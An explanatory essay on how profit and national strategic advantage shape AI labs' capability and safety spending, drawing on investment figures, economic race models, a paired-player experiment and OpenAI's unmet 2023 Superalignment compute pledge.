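# National strategic advantage and profit as drivers of AI development priorities and safety investment

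## What states and companies want from AI, and how that could shape it

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies build AI largely to earn money, and governments back them largely for strategic advantage, meaning a military, economic or political lead over rival states. Either aim may serve human wellbeing, though both are distinct from it. For example, a drug company earns money by curing people, and the citizens of a country with hostile neighbours have reason to want a strong state.

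Every AI lab has to divide its people and compute between capability research, which makes models able to do more, and safety research, which makes them less likely to cause serious harm through misuse or loss of human control. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that models need, and it is a lab's main cost. This split, and which capabilities a lab pursues first, plausibly depend on who funds the lab and what they want in return, though how much is disputed.

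### Who pays

In the United States, companies and their investors pay for nearly all AI development. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the 2026 capital spending plans of five firms at up to $828 billion in total. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta at most $145 billion, and SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, at most $88 billion. For comparison, American defence spending, the largest in the world, is roughly $1 trillion this fiscal year. The companies' plans include some spending outside AI, but data centres and chips have driven the rise. The four largest spenders spent a combined $31 billion a decade ago, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), and now expect to spend $720–740 billion in a single year, according to the investor guidance compiled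 in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). A wider count, including Oracle and the Chinese firms ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, comes to $957 billion for 2026, according to a TrendForce forecast reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

Much of this money is committed before anyone knows whether it will earn a return. In the third quarter, all but Microsoft of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's estimate of future spending commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The total combines short-term orders with leases of up to 30 years, and includes some items unrelated to data centres. Even so, a company with a 30-year lease on a data centre has a strong reason to keep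 selling services that use it.

Government funding for AI is much smaller than private investment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey, reports about $20.4 billion in American federal contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 alone. European governments committed about $3.7 billion in contracts over the same twelve years.

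The comparison understates what states do, for two reasons. First, China's government guidance funds, which are state-run investment funds, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That is more than the $131.8 billion in private Chinese investment that Stanford HAI records from 2013 to 2025. Second, the American count stops just before a large proposed increase in military spending. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Working Group, an office that tests drones and similar systems, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* describes a further $4.2 billion for government-owned computing, all of which depends on Congress passing a separate bill. Both figures are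 requests, which Congress often changes.

### Motive, incentive and selection

People who say that "profit drives AI" or "the race with China drives AI" may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

People who call profit or national advantage a driver of AI development may mean a motive, something the person in charge wants. President Trump stated such a motive in a September 2026 post, quoted in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026): "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" But these statements are easy to make. Two founders may release the same product in the same month even if one talks about humanity and the other about market share, so what leaders say about their aims needs checking against what they do.

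Or they may mean an incentive, a pressure that constrains leaders whatever they want. When Mills wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions. Mills describes companies that have to keep offering better models to justify those prices. Goldman Sachs expects the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, which somebody has to earn back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, told Mills that the companies live with a "continuous process of conflicted feelings" about whether to stop. This is one man's account, and he is a committed critic who thinks that nobody can scale AI safely. But if he is right, doubt is widespread among staff and the pace has not slowed, which is roughly what insiders would see if the incentive were constraining the companies.

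Selection is the least visible of the three. Investors and governments back the developers whose plans suit them, while the rest stay small or never start, so selection can shape AI without changing any developer's mind. Of some 5,500 private AI funding rounds in 2025, Stanford HAI counts 28 that exceeded $1 billion, and OpenAI's $40 billion round made up more than a tenth of the year's total. Chinese guidance funds select for both financial returns and the state's priorities, since they exist to serve both. Selection is hard to study because the labs that would have built something else are mostly missing from the record.

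The effect of appointing a more cautious chief executive depends on whether motives, incentives or selection mainly determine what an AI lab does. If motives do, the lab will become more cautious. If incentives do, the new chief executive will make much the same decisions as the last one. If selection does, the new chief executive may change the lab, but investors will then gradually move their money to a competitor that has not changed.

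### Why a profit-seeking company pays for safety at all

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, examined in detail how these pressures affect safety. A careful developer pays for testing and for research into side effects, gives up some lucrative products, such as certain kinds of facial recognition, and may reach the market late. They also identified three commercial reasons for care. Customers avoid products they believe to be dangerous, or pay less for them. Courts make companies compensate the people they injure. Regulators fine companies or ban their products. In most industries these incentives work together tolerably well without relying on managers' goodwill.

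Commercial incentives to invest in safety are weaker in AI than in some other industries. Customers can reward safety only if they can see it, and they can't inspect a large neural network, just as airline passengers can't inspect flight software. Waiting to see which systems cause accidents is a poor plan when an accident may be irreversible. Developers can't measure the risks well either, so a lab may spend too little on safety because it sincerely believes its systems are safer than they are.

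Liability gives companies only a limited incentive to prevent very large harms, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Mills notes that optimists, including Trump, cite civil or criminal liability as a reason to expect safe products, and for ordinary injuries they have a point. But suppose a lab worth $1 trillion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the expected loss to the lab's owners is at most $1 billion, so a lab that cared only about profit would pay no more than that to remove the risk. Courts also struggle with diffuse harm, such as a general decline of trust in what people read online, because no one company clearly caused it.

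Askell and colleagues found very little AI regulation in 2019. They doubted that regulators knew enough to write good rules, and noted that AI companies can move to another country. Since then, the European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California passed a law the following month that requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols. American federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. Stanford HAI quotes a December 2025 executive order that seeks to curb state AI laws in order to "enhance the United States' global AI dominance". Loosening rules for strategic advantage can weaken a lab's reasons to be careful, even if the lab receives no public money.

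Competition then makes things worse, on the argument of Askell and colleagues, even where all three commercial reasons are in place. If coming first is worth more than coming second, time spent on safety costs a lab some of its chance of winning. When one lab cuts its safety work to go faster, its rivals' prospects fall, and they have a reason to cut too. This is a race to the bottom, a danger that Stuart Armstrong and colleagues had already pointed out in a formal model of AI races. Askell and colleagues set it out as a choice between being careful and cutting corners. Let *p* be the probability, in a lab's own estimate, that its rival will be careful. Let *a* be the lab's payoff if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it cuts corners while the rival is careful, and *d* if both cut corners. The lab should be careful if

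*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Suppose *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1. The left side is then 3*p* and the right side is 3*p* + 1, so a lab does better by cutting corners whatever it believes about its rival. Both labs cut corners, and each gets 1 when it could have had 3. Now suppose a court or regulator penalizes any lab that cuts corners. The penalty reduces both *c* and *d*, and if it is larger than 1, care becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Askell and colleagues give a similar explanation for the drug industry, where speed to market is also valuable but law and liability have raised the "bottom" to a level most people accept. Where no such penalty exists, labs can work on other terms in the inequality by building trust (a higher *p*) or reducing what a careful lab loses when its rival cheats (a higher *b*). They can do both while still competing on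 their products.

Askell and colleagues' argument assumes that moving first brings a real advantage, which they admit may be false. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many markets they have done better than the pioneers. The analysis covers pessimistic scenarios and is not a forecast. Askell and colleagues also treated companies as pure profit-seekers, though they said outright that they did not believe this and warned that treating companies this way can help make it true.

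### Four rival hypotheses

Their discussion suggests four answers to the question of what determines how much safety work is done. Each implies something that readers could look for in company and government records.

1. Competition starves safety. Labs cut safety research, or hold it flat while everything else grows, as rivals draw level. Safety's share of compute should fall when a race tightens and recover if the labs reach an agreement that they can enforce.
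2. Safety pays. Customers, staff and regulators reward careful labs, and rivals copy them, which gives a race to the top. Spending should then be heaviest on the failures that customers notice.
3. A lead over rivals is what makes caution affordable. The further ahead a developer is, the less it gains by trading safety for speed. If so, leaders should actually spend some of their lead on caution, and a government that wants safety might sensibly begin by trying to get ahead. Formal race models have tested this idea with mixed results.
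4. The beliefs of founders and staff matter more than incentives. Companies consist of people who care what their products do, as Askell and colleagues stress. Labs that face the same market should then behave differently, and go on doing so when caution becomes expensive.

Commercial incentives can encourage some kinds of safety work and discourage others. A lab may spend freely to stop its model from insulting customers, because that is profitable, but underfund research into loss of control, because that work puts it at a competitive disadvantage. Total safety spending does not show this difference.

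### Where wellbeing parts from profit and power

Philosophers have three main accounts of wellbeing. One is that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good to live. Another is that it goes well when people get what they want, or what they would want if well informed. The third is that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The three accounts agree for most practical purposes. For example, an AI system that cures a painful disease makes people better off on all of them.

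Companies pursuing profit often produce large benefits for people too. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 Americans were getting $172 billion a year in consumer surplus from generative AI, up from $112 billion a year earlier. Consumer surplus is the difference between what people would be willing to pay for something and what they actually pay, and most of these tools are free or nearly so. But it measures how well the tools satisfy people's wants, which may not match how much they help. For example, a student who would pay a lot for a chatbot to write an essay adds to the total but may learn nothing.

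Profit can conflict with wellbeing when AI harms people other than those who decide to make or use it, which economists call a negative externality. For example, when a court buys biased software to predict which defendants will reoffend, the defendants bear the harm. Companies also have less incentive to do useful work when outsiders receive much of the benefit. A lab that publishes a safety technique, for instance, cannot charge everyone the technique protects. The pursuit of strategic advantage also affects outsiders, because one state's lead by definition puts other states behind, and the people in those states do not vote in its elections.

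Another gap is that company accounts record what users choose at the time but not whether they later regret it. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for four hours a night for a year, and then wishes they hadn't, looks the same in the accounts as a satisfied customer.

Safety researchers worry most about small chances of very large losses, because limits on liability weaken a company's incentive to prevent losses it would not fully pay for. States have a similar incentive problem. A government that accepts a slight risk of catastrophe to stay ahead gets the lead now, and in most years no catastrophe happens, so voters see little reason to object.

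### The test

If profit or strategic advantage shaped something, a different aim would have led to a different result. Analyzing each case therefore means estimating what developers would probably have built, or funders paid for, with a different objective. That outcome can't be observed, but comparisons can provide evidence about it: two labs with different owners in the same market, one lab before and after its incentives changed, or two arms of one government with different jobs.

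American federal spending is a small example of the last kind. In 2024, the Defense Department accounted for 74% of AI contract spending, according to Stanford HAI, while AI grants came mainly from the health department and the National Science Foundation, at roughly 40% each. The government paid for very different AI depending on which agency held the budget. Some of that difference would remain even if every agency wanted the same thing, because contracts buy finished systems and grants pay for research.

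The alternative also has to be one that could have happened. Alphabet's budget exists because investors expect a return, so a frontier lab with that budget and a charity's purpose is not a realistic comparison. A developer with purely public aims might have had something closer to the federal government's $20.4 billion over twelve years, and would have built less of everything, including safety research. Whether people would have been better off with slower and smaller AI is a separate question from whether its builders would have been more careful, and the two answers can differ in the same case.

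## Models and an experiment on racing and safety

Economists can use a simplified model of a race to study how competitors' aims affect what they do. They give the competitors a goal, work out what each would do, then change the goal or the rules and compare the results. The results depend heavily on a few assumptions, and some reverse when one of those assumptions changes.

### A race to finish first

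Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. This probability depends only on the winner's precautions, because the other teams never finish.

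A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Two software firms might have a fairly low *e*, since the loser's owners still live in a world with useful AI. Two hostile governments could have an *e* close to 1.

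Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *D*. To overtake, the follower has to choose a safety level more than *D* below the leader's. If the leader chooses *s*, the follower can therefore win with a safety level just under *s* − *D*, which is also roughly its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It holds back as long as

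*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without provoking a challenge, so it chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, it chooses 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and *e* = 0.5, it chooses 0.6 and the risk is 40%. The teams' skills and the technology are the same in both cases, so the difference in risk comes entirely from how much the teams mind losing.

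The formula supports the idea that a lead lets a developer be more cautious. It also shows a problem with basing policy on that idea, because only one side can be ahead. If a government pays its labs to catch up with a foreign leader and they cut the gap from 0.3 to 0.1, the risk at *e* = 1 rises from 70% to 90%.

In the full model, each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*. A high *µ* means that capability matters a lot compared with skipping precautions. With *µ* = 2 and enmity *e* = 1, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' report give an average disaster risk of 42% for two teams and 67% for five. The risk is higher with five teams because the best two usually have similar capabilities. If enmity falls to 0.5, the two-team risk falls to 23%.

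In this example, more knowledge increases the risk. The risk is 33% if each of the two teams knows only its own capability, and zero if neither knows even that. A team that can't tell whether the race is close has little reason to accept a definite increase in danger for a slightly better chance of winning. The model's assumption that teams choose only once, and so can't watch each other and respond, matters a great deal.

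### More competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. The model centres on how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

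Each firm also expects to gain from someone achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method, treating a lab's decision to invest as an option it can exercise now or later. In what that paper calls the "suicide region", firms invest and deploy as fast as they can despite expecting to lose money.

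These results could explain why some lab leaders warn about catastrophe while spending billions to build the technology. They may be sincere, and may want rules that bind everyone because they would fall behind if they slowed down alone. But an insincere leader would do the same, so this behaviour is weak evidence of motives.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With only a few firms, extra resources can reduce risk because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability research, but in a crowded race they increase it. A tax on compute could therefore reduce risk in a crowded market and increase it in a market with few firms.

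### When both sides fear the same disaster

Competitors who can watch each other have more options. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety advances at a constant rate *g*, between 0 and 1, regardless of what the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Once it passes that level, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk generally grows with the gap. "Pacing" means advancing exactly as fast as safety.

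A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's. Whether the firms race depends on the "effective hazard", the constant disaster rate at which racing forever would be worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual, changing risk. There are three cases.

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race. The extra growth from racing together is worth more to them than the danger costs.
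- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races, so constant racing is no longer stable.
- In between, racing and pacing are both stable. Each firm races if it expects the other to race, and paces if it expects the other to do the same.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example of the middle case, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5. The two cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, and they set the hazard at 0.9. Two firms that are level each get a payoff of 0.40 if they pace together, some 16% more than the roughly 0.345 they get if they race. But suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race no matter what. The leader gets 0.3396 if it slows to the safe speed until the rival catches up and 0.3448 if it keeps racing, so it keeps racing for a gain of about 1.5%.

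A lead doesn't necessarily make the leader cautious here, unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' formula. If safety is far enough behind, the leader prefers to race forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and the leader's existing models would remain dangerous in the meantime.

The middle case also gives firms a strong reason to want information about each other. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay *L* between a lab building a model and its rival finding out. A firm that secretly races during that time gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). With *g* = 0.5 and a six-month delay, that lead equals three months of full-speed progress. Firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short, unless the danger is high enough to keep them at that pace whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, follow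 their internal work.

This looks like the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' result, in which information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ mostly because of what a team can do with the information. In a race with one move, a team that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut corners and no other use for the knowledge. In a long race, a firm can agree to go slowly because it will notice if its rival speeds up.

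Trust matters for the same reason. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a harsher game in which a firm that stops can never start again. When monitoring is very noisy, a firm learns of its rival's stop too late to stop in return, and in some equilibria neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, this happens in every equilibrium. With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

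In both games, the firms hold back only to protect their own profits. A disaster that killed many people but left their income intact would give them no reason to slow down.

### How much of the race comes from the prize

Two separate pressures push labs to go faster than they would if they decided together. The first is the contest, in which a lab that arrives first improves its chance of commercial leadership at its rivals' expense. The second is the hazard externality, in which a lab that speeds up adds to a danger all the labs share but counts only its own part of the possible loss.

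In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to measure the two by modeling three identical labs during a "takeoff period". This period begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Compute doubles every six months, and better models make research faster.

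The monthly danger at capability level *F* is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × (speed of progress)] × e^(−*S*).

The first term is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, which accumulates every month. The second is the danger of training a stronger one. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts all later danger to about 36% of what it would have been. If the labs slow down, they therefore spend more months exposed to each model, but they know more about safety by the time they reach the next.

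A lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by enough to make up for what the lab loses. Under a common rule that sets one research share for everyone, the labs lose only the interest on a month's wait, which Gan puts at 0.25%. For a racing lab the required reduction is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the interest rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With three labs, *Nr* comes to 0.75%. The externality is responsible for two thirds of that, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it causes. The contest adds 7.5%. So a racing lab demands a reduction of about 8.3% before it will wait a month, 33 times as much as the labs would demand if they chose together.

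The table gives the results for a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The 37 months in the second row comes from putting the research share into Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Who sets the pace | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing labs that count all the hazard from their own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
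| Racing labs with no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The labs in the last row seek profit, just like the labs in the first. The common rule maximizes their joint earnings and gives no weight to customers or anyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe, yet it lengthens the time from 18 months to 69. In this model, then, replacing greedy owners would matter less than stopping them from competing for the lead.

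How much each pressure contributes depends on the order in which Gan removes them, because the two pressures multiply each other. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the externality closes only 39%. The contest's average share is therefore 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, and the externality accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

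A more basic reason for care with these figures is that Gan assumed racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest therefore accounts for whatever interest and the externality leave unexplained. Real labs might devote that much compute to research for reasons the model omits, such as the founders' beliefs or the hope of selling better models next year. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs are all judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, produces the assumed behaviour. Gan describes the whole exercise as illustrative.

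The case for slowing down also depends on safety researchers learning something useful in the extra time. If they learn nothing, delay only prolongs the danger, and labs would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

In Gan's model, a safety requirement reduces risk much less if labs can still choose how much compute to put into research. A rule that raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% but leaves its research share free lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%, because the racing labs respond to the lower danger by putting all their remaining compute into capability research. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4.1%. The model exaggerates this response because it assumes that labs earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period and so lose nothing by abandoning them, but the direction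 seems plausible. Gan draws the same lesson for safety audits under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

One lab acting alone does little better. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction if the same limit bound everyone. UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, in which rivals should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution, and all of them can end up better off. In both models, large restraint by one lab makes the others slow down somewhat. For small changes, Gan finds that the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and that they may speed up if the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab gets anyway.

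### Where compute for safety should come from

A regulator that wants more compute for safety research has to take it from serving customers or from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares these two options for a single lab that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers.

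If the compute for safety comes from customers' share, new models arrive on the same dates as before, but customers get less service in the meantime. Taking it from capability research instead leaves customers' share intact but slows progress. Safety researchers then get more time before each new model, though people are also exposed to the current one for longer. The delay also postpones the end of the takeoff period, when the lab no longer needs compute for capability research and customers may be able to use what it frees.

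Where the lab should take compute from therefore depends on what share of its compute customers will get after the takeoff period. In Gan's main scenario, the lab should take compute only from customers if that share will be more than 63.5%. Below that, it makes sense to take some from capability research too. If all the freed compute can go to customers, their share rises to 95%, so the lab should take compute only from them. If none of it can, because the lab built its data centres for training and they serve customers badly, the share stays at 45%, so the lab should take some from research too.

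If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The lab should do more of the safety work early, because what it learns at the start reduces the danger for the rest of the period. Under the rules Gan tested, slowing capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point for the same loss of services.

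That conclusion changes if the regulator asks for more. Customers lose little when a lab takes a small amount of their compute, but each further cut hurts them more. If they have to give up about a third of their services, taking the compute from capability research does less harm, whatever happens later. The same is true if the lab already uses most of its compute for research. Gan puts the turning point at a research share of 64%, and notes that in one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

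These numbers assume the same scenario as Gan's racing model, except that a regulator holds the lab to its research share. In the racing model, a lab with more safety research goes faster. Much of the benefit of customer-funded safety could disappear if nobody stopped the lab from speeding up.

### An experiment with paired players

In the models, competitors calculate correctly and expect each other to do so. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, each of whom played a company racing one other player to develop a technology.

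In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Two safe players earned 1 point each for the round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Once five rounds had been played, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, or the two split them if they tied.

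A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all of their points. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Unsafe choices were common in all three groups, which isn't surprising because the rules strongly reward occasional unsafe choices. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses unsafe just once, that player finishes half a step ahead and gets 110.4 points. Even in the 90% group, one unsafe choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so that player can still expect about 99 points. Players therefore have a reason to choose unsafe even if they don't fear falling behind. But if both players in that group choose unsafe every round, they can expect about 7 points each.

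The data didn't support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players in the 90% group chose unsafe about as often as those in the 60% group (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations). Players' general attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices either. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. The test statistics and regressions indicate more unsafe play at 10%, as one would expect, but a figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

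The finding in the title came from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after seeing these results. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. In a regression on 2,888 decisions, the odds that a player chose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This effect was much smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of model they had preregistered, which lets each pair have its own overall level of risk-taking.

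The evidence about falling behind is weaker still. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After their own unsafe choice, by contrast, players were slightly more likely to choose unsafe again if they were ahead. A simpler regression without these distinctions shows no sign that players took more risks when behind. The paper's title describes the data less well than "players copied their rivals" would.

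Copying fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, in which each side does what it expects the other to do. But the experiment can't show that competition caused the risk-taking, because every player had a rival. It also provides little evidence about shared catastrophe, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Unlike the players, labs and governments decide over months, and their lawyers, investors, voters and staff may object. A company might be more cautious than a stranger playing for points online, or less cautious because it has far more to win.

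### What changes when the assumptions do

Much of this research assumes that safety slows a lab down, that there is one large prize, and that a disaster harms everyone. Each of these assumptions is doubtful in some cases.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if precautions don't slow development, every team chooses complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero. But firms can still have a reason to hurry when they have no reason to skip precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety takes no money and doesn't slow firms down, yet they still let development get ahead of it whenever the danger is low enough.

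Safety research might also help a lab make better products, as people who hope for a race to the top expect, and competition would then encourage it. But labs might still use some of the added safety to go faster. Gan considers safety research that produces 25% more knowledge for the same effort. If the labs kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up their research, the chance falls only to 66%. Across the cases where safety research becomes more productive, the faster race cancels roughly 26–34% of the gain in safety.

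The advantage of a head start makes more difference. When a head start improves a lab's odds only half as much as in Gan's main scenario, racing labs cut capability research from 50% of their compute to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. The result depends on how much arriving first is worth, which Askell and colleagues had already questioned and nobody has measured.

Companies could also reduce the prize on purpose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines a pledge by AI firms to share very large profits, and looks for conditions in which they would rationally sign it and then be fully safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, sharing lowers enmity (*e*). If *e* falls from 1 to 0.3, a leader with a lead of 0.3 goes from a 70% risk of disaster to none. Publishing research would go further. Gan finds that if every lab released its capability findings immediately,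 nobody could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

States would find this harder than companies would, because they can't share a lead over each other the way firms can share profits. If strategic advantage is the aim, *e* is likely to stay high, and the models predict less caution than for firms that only want money.

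The effect of dropping the last assumption depends on who is harmed instead. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* points out, a disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves every firm with nothing. Suppose the losing firm keeps half its possible payoff when the winner's AI fails, perhaps because the market is open again. The follower is then more willing to let the leader take the risk of going first. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.53 instead of 0.3, and the risk falls from 70% to 47%. But if the harm falls on the public and spares both firms, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model lose the fear that sustains pacing, and they race.

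Liability makes labs pay for the harm they cause. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33% when labs take into account all the hazard from their own research, even while they continue to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that liability can help prevent even a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for, because the faults that might cause one could also cause smaller accidents that a company can pay for. A lab can't know which will happen, so the threat of an ordinary lawsuit gives it a reason to prevent both. Governments that build or deploy AI systems themselves are much harder to sue.

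## How much OpenAI and Anthropic spend on safety

Gan's race model assumes that each lab gives 5% of its compute to safety research. Few real labs publish such a figure, and the available numbers measure different things. The best-known number comes from a promise OpenAI made in 2023, which people who knew the work say it did not keep.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to the problem over that time.

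The words "to date" limited the pledge to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023, excluding anything it acquired later. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If its compute grew at that rate, the pledged amount would have been about 7% of the total by mid-2024, 2% by mid-2025 and less than 1% by mid-2026.

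The timing was vague too. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024 that nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or little at first and most at the end. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that its compute never came close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI could still have argued that it had until 2027 to deliver.

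Sutskever and Leike both left that month. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic. Sutskever's reasons are less clear. He had voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, six months earlier, but when he left he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. OpenAI then dissolved Superalignment and moved its remaining members to other research teams.

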